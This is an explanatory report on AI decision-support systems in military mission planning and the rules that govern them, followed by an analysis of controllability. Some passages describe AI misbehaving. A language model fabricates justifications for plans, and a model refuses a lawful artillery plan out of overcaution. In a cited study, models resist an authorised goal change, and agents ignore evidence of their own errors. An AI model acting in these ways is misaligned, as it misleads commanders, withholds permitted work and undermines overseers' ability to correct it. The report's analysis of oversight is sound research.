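# Controllability and compliance requirements for AI in military mission planning and decision support

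## What AI planning and decision-support systems do

A military decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers information, assessments or options to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. This lets them do tasks that nobody could write rules for, such as finding a vehicle in a satellite photograph, but it also makes it hard to follow how they get from input to output.

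The American Maven Smart System is the best documented of the newer systems. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are of the same kind, and China is experimenting with its own. Most published journalism and research on these systems concerns targeting, although supply, air scheduling and routine paperwork also involve too much data for too few staff.

### From mission to orders

A headquarters staff plans in a set order. In the US Army's version, the military decision-making process, the staff receive a mission from the headquarters above them and collect maps, higher orders, and reports on the enemy and their own units. They analyse the mission by separating facts from assumptions and working out what tasks it contains, what limits apply and what the enemy will probably do. Next they develop several candidate plans, called courses of action, and play each through against likely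 enemy responses. They compare the plans on criteria such as risk, speed and ammunition use. The commander then chooses one, alters it or tells the staff to do more work. Once the commander has settled on a plan, the staff write the orders that tell each unit what to do.

AI output can enter at nearly every step. During analysis, software labels objects in imagery, merges reports onto one map and summarises documents. A language model can then suggest plans. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe systems that also evaluate and rank the alternatives. After the commander has chosen, software can turn the plan into formatted orders.

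Each planning step relies on the results of the one before. If an image model labels a dozen lorries as rocket launchers during analysis and nobody corrects it, every course of action will respond to a threat that isn't there, and even a careful comparison will only identify the best response to that threat. The person who approves the final plan may therefore be relying on machine output that entered several steps earlier and is no longer recognizable as such.

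The US air tasking cycle, which plans a day of air missions, takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flight. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), goes through the cycle stage by stage and proposes uses for AI in most stages.

| Stage, with hours before the flying day | What the staff produce | Proposed role for AI |
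|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance, 72–60 | A directive for air operations | Outside the paper's scope |
| Target development, 60–36 | A prioritised target list | One shared store of target data in place of spreadsheets and slides |
| Weaponeering (matching weapons to targets), within 48–18 | Weapons, aircraft and units for each target | Collects data on what is available; planners keep the judgement |
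| Allocation, within 48–18 | A master attack plan | Computes the assignment and schedule |
| Order production, 18–12 | The air tasking order and its supporting documents | Generates the documents from the plan |
| Execution, the flying day itself | The missions | Outside the paper's scope |
| Assessment, during and after | Damage and mission reports | Language models and agents could speed up the processing |

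Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider adoption, think AI tools are unlikely to do weaponeering reliably and would leave it to experienced planners. They are much more confident that AI can handle allocation, because parcel companies solve a similar scheduling problem every day. The existing process also has faults. Different commands often hold different copies of the same target spreadsheet, so a planner with an old copy may not know that someone has moved a building to the no-strike list.

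### Six functions

Writers on the subject offer no single agreed definition of an AI decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define one by six things that it does, and by their account a system must do all six:

- **Ingest.** It takes in data of many kinds, from sensor reports and weather to chat messages and readiness figures, connects them, and keeps the resulting store of knowledge up to date.
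- **Generate.** It produces information suited to the user's job. An air defender gets a list of possible threats and the units able to intercept them; a logistics planner gets the units most likely to run short.
- **Enable.** It lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- **Automate.** It carries out routine steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending an order.
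- **Share.** It passes all or part of its knowledge to other authorised users, filtered by classification and need.
- **Interface.** It exchanges data directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

In this definition, only "generate" matches the common idea of a machine that gives advice. "Automate" and "interface" also cover execution. In the Army's version of Maven, for example, once a person approves, the software sends target information and fire orders to the relevant artillery units. A chatbot on a staff officer's laptop would not meet this definition, though its draft could also influence a commander.

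### One recommendation, four kinds of model

Ammunition resupply is a good example because it involves no choice of target. An artillery force that finds and engages targets faster also uses up its ammunition faster. At present, the staff forecast what each unit will need, collect reports of what it has, prepare an order, and plan how to move the ammunition from the supply point to the guns. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and much of the coordination is done by voice, email and chat.

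Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to ammunition supply. Maven already holds the planned targets, which software could use to forecast demand. If it also had live stock levels, the state of the transport units and a map of usable roads, it could plan deliveries and keep a draft ammunition order ready for a commander to review. In July 2026 this was a proposal, although the Army was developing parts of it. Suppose such a system recommends sending the next convoy to one artillery battery before another, by a northern road instead of a shorter southern one. Several quite different kinds of model could produce that recommendation.

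An image classifier produces a label, usually with a confidence score. It might take a drone photograph of a road and return "bridge, damaged", but it does not recommend a route for a convoy.

An optimiser produces a plan by searching the possible assignments of trucks, loads and roads for the one that scores best on a stated objective, such as the lowest total of delivery time plus a penalty for danger. The plan must stay within limits such as truck capacity and each battery's minimum need. Whoever sets the size of the penalty decides how many minutes of delay a given risk to the drivers is worth. The plan is "best" only for that objective and those data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco illustrate the point with an air mission. A target needs four missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may use, and a squadron has two aircraft that can carry two each, with two pilots free.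 Unless the pilots' qualifications are in the data, the software cannot determine whether the squadron can fly the mission.

A language model produces text, so it could condense forty stock reports into a paragraph, draft the convoy's orders, or answer an officer who asks why the northern road ranked first. If the optimiser chose the road, the language model generates its explanation separately, and that explanation may not match the optimiser's calculation. According to a CSET summary of decision-support risks, language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications.

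An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal and uses software tools, with limited human input between steps. Here it might query the stock database, detect a missing report, estimate the missing figure, run the optimiser, write the order and place it in the commander's queue. Its output is a series of actions, some of which alter records in other systems. The commander sees the finished order but may not see the estimate it relies on.

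Citing differences like these, Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop debating military "AI" as one thing, since a criticism of one kind of system will not always apply to another. That seems right for separate systems, but in a combined system an error in one component can affect the others. For example, a classifier's wrong label can cause a road to be marked as closed in the optimiser's data, and the language model may then generate a fluent explanation for the resulting detour.

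### Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to bring AI into military operations and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The early problem was that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics company, then became the main industry partner.

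The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, did much to move the project from intelligence analysis to targeting. Its first test of Maven Smart System, the project's software platform, in August 2020 did not go especially well. The corps kept developing the system through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which troops find, check, prioritise and strike practice targets, first in simulation and later with live rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, with company engineers working beside the soldiers. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

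*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how people use the system. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone imagery. The user selects it, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. In 2024, the installation at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. The system also included language-model tools for searching documents and building assistants.

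The best-known claim about Maven, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in 2026, is that 20 people accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's original 2024 wording was softer. She wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people in its own cell, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. Her study was based on interviews and one exercise that the researchers attended in June 2023, and it does not source or break down either headcount.

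Records from 2003 suggest that the two numbers may not count the same thing. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a compilation of statistics from the air campaign, puts the staff of the entire air operations centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. The centre ran a campaign of more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Only 156 missions were against time-sensitive targets, and 686 were against other targets that emerged at short notice. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the war, describes the cell that handled time-sensitive targets as a 25-person team that worked with other planners in the centre before any attack went ahead.

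If the 2,000 refers to the whole centre, as the closeness of the figures suggests, the comparison sets one cell in an exercise against the headquarters of an air war. Comparing the two cells would give about 20 people against 25, but that would understate Maven's saving, because the 2003 cell relied on the people around it for data that Maven now displays on screen. Cukor has said that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven very probably saves a great deal of labour, but no one has published the like-for-like count needed to support the claim of a hundredfold saving.

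The system's spread is easier to document. Palantir's first large contract for it, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years and initially covered five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function; a year later the Defense Department raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that all of them were using the system, and by then US forces were also relying on it in the war with Iran. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted 20,000 active users in May 2025. CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 for 2026 is extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

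On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A program of record has its own line in the defence budget, so the order moved Maven from experimental towards permanent funding.

### Advice and weapons

Nadibaidze and colleagues, following the International Committee of the Red Cross, define an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone has activated it. With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to act on its output. The distinction matters in law and policy because rules such as US Directive 3000.09 deal with autonomy in weapons. Whether a system counts as autonomous depends on how people set it up as well as on its software. For example, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems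 have been able to engage incoming missiles automatically since the 1980s when their operators switch them to that mode.

A recommendation can shape a lethal decision, in part by limiting what people consider. A commander who picks from three ranked strike options has not considered a fourth that the software left out, and an analyst who reviews the objects in yellow boxes may never look at the unmarked vehicle beside them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools could reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both can be true, but if the time for review also shrinks, the final decision involves less scrutiny. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against taking the word "support" at face value, because a system can also diminish the role of the person it is meant to help.

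Even the resupply system has indirect lethal consequences. If a convoy goes to one artillery battery instead of another, the battery left without supplies may be unable to fire the next day, which changes which targets can be hit and which troops have artillery cover. Few people would call the software a weapon, and the officer who approves the delivery may not think of it as a decision about force.

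### Two meanings of compliance

"Compliance" has two meanings in this field. To a military lawyer or a procurement official, a system is compliant if it conforms to law and policy, which means that its developers tested it as the rules require, its users stay within its approved purpose, and its use respects the law of armed conflict. AI developers often use the word to mean that a model carries out an instruction instead of refusing it.

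A model can follow an instruction that breaks the rules or refuse one that is lawful. Suppose an officer working from an outdated list asks a language model to draft a strike order against a building that is now on the no-strike list. If the model writes the order, it complies with the instruction and its output helps to break the rules. If the officer instead asks for a lawful artillery plan, the model may decline because its training has made it avoid violent subjects. This refusal breaks no law, but it leaves the officer without a plan, possibly when one is urgently needed. Evaluators therefore cannot treat a high rate of obedience as evidence of legality, or a refusal as evidence that the request was unlawful.

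A supplier's contract terms are separate from both the law and the model's behavior, though public debate often confuses them. CSIS recounts that in 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models had powered Maven's language functions, refused a Defense Department demand to permit "any lawful use" and to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Those terms bound the customer and could forbid uses that the law allows, but they did not determine how the model would respond to a request.

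## Which rules apply to decision-support systems

Most decision-support systems are not weapons, so the best-known American rule on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover them, but other rules do. The law of war applies to any attack they help plan, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 applies to AI throughout the national security agencies, and the Defense Department has had ethical principles for AI since 2020. Some of these rules concern the software itself, such as how its developers must test it, while others concern only what a person does with its output. Much of the dispute about gaps in the rules is about whether rules on the person's decision are enough.

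### The scope of Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It lists seven exclusions, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and, last, "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A program that schedules ammunition convoys or drafts orders clearly falls under that last exclusion.

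*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the directive also does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. According to the memo, policymakers have neglected such software because they wrongly assume that it preserves human judgement as long as it only influences the use of force and does not carry it out.

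Their reading holds for most systems, but targeting software is a harder case. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so the directive has its own. Its glossary classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes weapons whose software finds possible targets, points them out to the operator or prioritises them. The directive therefore covers some machine advice about targets. If the sight on an armoured vehicle highlights enemy vehicles for the gunner, the software is part of a weapon system and the department has to test it as such. An identical image model could run in Maven at a headquarters and highlight the same vehicles for an analyst without being part of any weapon.

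The exclusion probably applies to Maven, though the wording leaves some room to argue that Maven is part of a weapon system. The department's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons plus the equipment, people and services that make it self-sufficient, and the Army's version of Maven can send approved fire orders straight to artillery units. But a battery can also take its orders by radio, so it does not depend on Maven to fire.

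The classification matters because the Department of Defense directive's requirements for semi-autonomous weapons do not extend to software outside a weapon system. Developers must test a semi-autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon's technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The military services must also certify that operators have had suitable training and ensure that lawyers review each purchase or modification for consistency with the law of war.

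The directive's most demanding step is a review by three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So even if the department treated targeting software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the software would require testing and a legal review but not the senior review.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to extend the directive to decision support. Their version would make one person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The department would also have to preserve logs and readable traces of the model's reasoning, and legal review would be compulsory. Reviewing every target at every stage would use up much of the staff time that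 these systems save, while keeping logs and making one person accountable would take far less.

The department could impose such duties through a separate policy, which might suit software that changes every few weeks better than this directive, which was designed for missiles and drones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for the more modest change of tightening the directive's existing definitions.

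### The law of war and targeting rules

A military lawyer could argue that existing rules already cover decision-support systems. Under the law of war, a commander who approves a strike has to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the expected civilian harm, whether the target came from an analyst, a spreadsheet or Maven. Defense Department Directive 2311.01 also requires the department's personnel to comply with the law of war in every armed conflict. American targeting procedures require staff to validate targets, check no-strike lists and estimate collateral damage. None of these duties has an exception for machine-generated recommendations.

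The law of war applies to an attack and to the people who decide on it, but it does not generally require anyone to measure the error rate of decision-support software beforehand. Suppose an image model mistakes one farm lorry in ten for a rocket launcher, and nobody has measured this. A commander approves a strike on a misidentified lorry after checks that were reasonable at the time, and the strike kills civilians. The commander may have broken no law, because the law of war judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. Mandatory testing could have revealed the problem before anyone relied on the model.

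Targeting rules are also barely relevant to much of what decision-support systems do. A resupply plan, for example, is not an attack, so there is no target to validate or collateral damage to estimate.

International law contains one duty that applies to equipment before anyone uses it. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain and most other NATO members are parties. The United States is not, and reviews its weapons under its own directives. Lawyers can disagree about whether targeting software is a means or method of warfare. A narrow reading covers only the things that do the harm and the ways of using them. A broader reading also covers software that largely determines whom a force attacks, because that software is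 part of how the force fights. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use the same phrase in their proposal for compulsory legal reviews, which would settle the question for the Defense Department.

Their criticism of the directive is sound, but American commanders still have plenty of law to follow when they act on machine advice. The people who develop and buy the software have far fewer binding duties.

### NSPM-11

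The broadest current American rule is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Because it concerns AI in general, it covers decision support as well as weapons. It has four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must speed up their use of AI and remove unnecessary barriers to it.
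- **Adaptation.** They must draw on commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and may customise it or build their own where commercial products do not fit.
- **Assurance.** They must ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that it operates in accordance with law and policy, and that no supplier can disable it or secretly alter it. They must also test it.
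- **Accountability.** They may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

The last pillar makes commanders accountable only for obligations concerning Americans' civil liberties and privacy, a narrower scope than its name suggests. If software wrongly recommends a strike on a building abroad, the relevant provision is the assurance pillar's general requirement that AI comply with applicable law.

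The memorandum is a presidential order, so it binds the agencies, whose heads answer to the president. It affects suppliers through their contracts. Outsiders cannot enforce it in court, because a closing clause rules out any legal right against the government. Its implementation depends on available funds, and a later president could cancel it as easily as this one cancelled the memorandum before it.

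That predecessor was National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024. Its accompanying framework banned certain uses of AI and set minimum practices, including testing and risk assessment, for "high-impact" uses. A use could count as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. This test suits decision support well because it depends on how much people rely on the output, so it can cover software that doesn't control weapons. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. NSPM-11 contains a general duty to test, but no comparable set of minimum practices for risky uses.

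A governance policy for AI in national security systems is supposed to provide those details. The memorandum assigns the policy to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards for classified and military networks. It tells them to follow the rules for civilian agencies, such as the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, as closely as is appropriate. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. If the drafters keep that test, the new policy could regulate target recommendations far more directly than Directive 3000.09 does.

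The governance policy, a classified annex, a plan for access to computing resources and an update to Directive 3000.09 were all due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The department must then review the directive every year. Agencies had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review, draw up a joint strategy on AI risk and introduce a training curriculum.

No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have finished one without releasing it, but the latest public version is still the one from January 2023. It is unclear whether the governance policy exists yet, and the annex is classified.

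Senator Gallego (2026) worried instead that the directive would be revised too quickly. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the use of human judgement.

Observers disagree about whether NSPM-11 tightens or loosens the rules. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a turn towards caution, because Trump's 2025 directives mainly aimed to remove regulatory barriers and this one requires rigorous testing. EPIC, a privacy organisation, takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. Klare has a point if the memorandum is compared with Trump's own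 earlier orders, but it is much less specific than the framework that accompanied NSM-25. How strict the new rules are will depend largely on the governance policy.

### The Defense Department's AI ethical principles

The Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in a memorandum of February 2020. Directive 3000.09 reproduces them:

- **Responsible.** Personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the development and use of AI.
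- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable.** Each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable.** The department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

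The principles apply to all of the department's AI, so they cover convoy-planning software as well as missiles. For example, if the department had approved a language model only for summarising stock reports, a staff officer who used it to choose routes would violate the "reliable" principle by going outside the model's defined use.

The principles, however, have less force for decision support than for weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with them. For AI outside weapon systems, their authority comes from the 2020 memorandum and a second one from May 2021, in which the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed them and set out six "tenets" for putting them into practice. The department calls this approach Responsible AI, and in 2022 it published a plan with 64 lines of effort to carry it out.

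The best evidence on the current standing of the principles and tenets is *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO still describes the principles as the basis of the department's approach. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the document containing the tenets is a memo, "so it's not a department instruction".

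GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, as KJZZ reported, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment, which the tenets encourage. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey shows that a project can proceed without following the tenets, but it covered too few of the 378 projects that the department had reported by February 2026 to show how common these problems are.

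The office in charge is also short of people. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026, and the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was restructuring. The council where different parts of the department discuss Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing shortage but had done neither by 22 October.

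The department has changed what it means by Responsible AI. According to GAO, Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy directs the department to use models free from supplier usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Nobody appears to have revoked the five principles, but the department's leadership now puts more weight on speed and freedom of use.

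The department has more detailed rules for AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. These rules would apply to a programmer who used AI to write part of Maven for the department, but not to a staff officer who uses AI to write a course of action. The ethical principles contain no comparably detailed procedure.

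### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn some of these policies into statute through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy, and it began to do so in the act for fiscal 2026. Section 1533 provides for a team that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Section 1535 requires a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and produce a policy on evaluating, adopting and governing such systems. These bodies may later write standards, but the sections themselves set none for a planning tool already in use.

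The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 bill, finished on 10 June 2026, goes much further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would write the directive's existing review process into law and spell out what human judgement requires of a system's design. Operators would need adequate monitoring data and the ability to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

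It is less certain how much of this would apply to decision support. The committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The heading of the Coons-Reed provision names "artificial intelligence capabilities acquisition" alongside autonomous weapons, so the provision appears broader than Directive 3000.09. The effect on Maven would depend on how the final law defined its terms and which duties it attached to each kind of system. A duty to record the logic of target selection would suit software that ranks targets but would mean little for a convoy planner, which would need to record why it preferred one road or one battery.

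Enforcement is another weak point. The committee would make the Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that covered systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang points out that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It instructs the department to update its directive on autonomous systems and military AI with many of the same issues in mind, but gives the department more discretion. If the House version prevailed, the department would in effect decide whether the directive covered decision support.

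Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still described the bill's final contents as unsettled. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in the bill for a new autonomous warfare command was in doubt. The command is separate from the rules on human judgement and records, which negotiators may have changed since June.

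### Britain, NATO, the EU and the Political Declaration

Unlike Directive 3000.09, Britain's main policy document applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence's work, so it covers planning tools whether or not they count as weapons. The ministry published the document, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Its first part is mandatory for the ministry and the armed forces, but it is an internal policy that the ministry can rewrite without going to Parliament. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee its application across the ministry and report publicly on their progress in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

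NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The list closely resembles the five American principles, which do not include lawfulness as a separate principle. The allies have committed to applying NATO's principles to the AI they develop or consider deploying, including decision support. The commitment is political, and NATO cannot penalise an ally that ignores it. A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps turn the principles into practical standards, but each government has to carry them out.

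The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is legally binding and carries substantial fines, but it does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company operates them. Systems that also have civilian uses can still fall under the Act. If an army and a civilian disaster agency shared a logistics planner, for example, the Act could cover the agency's use but not the army's. A supplier that sells a general-purpose language model to the public in Europe also has duties under the Act, even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. Those duties concern the civilian market and give no one the power to inspect how a headquarters uses the model to plan an operation.

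The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. In its account of the declaration, the State Department explicitly counted decision-support systems as military AI. The endorsing states agree to give military AI well-defined uses, test it, make its methods auditable and train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias. They also agree that senior officials will oversee applications with serious consequences, including those that are not weapons. The declaration addresses several of the concerns that Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise, but it is not legally binding and has no body to check compliance.

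| Instrument | Does it cover decision support? | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes, when people use it to plan or carry out attacks | Yes, on states and individuals | States, through commanders and courts; international courts in some cases |
| Directive 3000.09 (public text of 2023) | No, unless the software is part of a weapon system | Yes, within the Defense Department | Senior department officials and the military services |
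| NSPM-11 | Yes | Yes, on federal agencies; outsiders cannot enforce it in court | The president and agency heads |
| Defense Department AI ethical principles | Yes | By directive for weapons; by memorandum for other AI | The Chief Digital and AI Office oversees; the services and agencies carry out |
| Fiscal 2027 defence bill (Senate committee text) | Possibly, depending on the final definitions | Not unless enacted | The department's test office, with oversight by Congress |
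| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes, within the UK defence ministry | The ministry, through its Responsible AI Senior Officers |
| NATO principles of responsible use | Yes | No, a political commitment | Each ally for itself |
| EU AI Act | No, where the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | Yes, for systems within its scope | The European Commission and national authorities, with no role in excluded uses |
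| Political Declaration | Yes | No | Nobody |

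## What it means for a military AI system to be controllable

NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum does "emphasize the right things". The White House defined all four terms but set no minimum level for any of them and no deadline for a correction to take effect. The standard testing methods that agencies must produce under the memorandum may eventually set these requirements. Until then, a claim that a system has all four properties is hard to prove or disprove.

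### Reliable, robust, steerable, controllable

Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". If the ammunition planner from the earlier example produces a usable delivery plan in 99 of 100 exercises, it is reliable under exercise conditions. But a commander can infer little from that result about how reliable it would be in a war where half the stock reports arrive late and enemy jamming makes the trucks' positions uncertain.

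Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. This definition doesn't specify how far outside those conditions the system must keep performing, or what level of performance is enough. A claim of robustness is therefore only useful if it states both, as in "plans remain usable when a third of the reports are missing".

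Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. An optimiser is fairly easy to steer, because an officer who raises the penalty for danger can see the plan shift towards safer roads. A language model is harder to steer because, although the user can rewrite its instructions or the supplier can retrain it, nobody can calculate beforehand exactly how either change will affect its output.

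Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It depends on the headquarters as well as the software. The same planning system could be controllable in a headquarters where an officer watches its output and can cancel an order, but not in one where nobody has the time or permission to do this. A supplier therefore cannot provide controllability on its own, though its power to alter or withdraw the model can reduce the armed forces' control.

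A system can have some of these properties and lack others. A planner that is right nearly every time but sends its orders straight to units, with no way to recall them, is reliable but hard to correct. Its high success rate can make correction harder still. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) points out that people who supervise dependable automation pay less attention to it and are less prepared to step in when it fails. A language model that follows every change of priorities but plans deliveries to the wrong valley because one report misspelled a village's name is steerable but fragile. A crude program that gets one plan in five wrong can still be controllable if a clerk checks each plan before it leaves the office.

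Experimental evidence also suggests that robustness and steerability can conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund, told them to maximise profit, and then sent messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps, with only minor lapses. In another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before it answers, but the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit.

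The two models that failed to switch after an authorised change had resisted unauthorised pressure well. The test was somewhat unfair to them, because the researchers edited the original instruction without announcing the change, whereas a commander would normally announce it. The models also date from 2025. Still, an agency that tested only for steadiness under pressure would have given both models good marks.

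### From observation to recovery

By definition, controllability requires the ability to monitor and correct a system. In a headquarters, this means someone must observe what the system is doing, recognise when something is wrong, have the authority and technical means to intervene, intervene before harm occurs, and restore a safe state.

Observation requires seeing the estimates behind a plan as well as the finished plan, which can hide them. The definition also includes outcomes, so someone has to check whether the ammunition arrived.

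A fault can go unrecognised even when the evidence of it is available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. Errors entered at a median of 18 percent of the way through a run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67 percent of the run's length. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents' own record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it.

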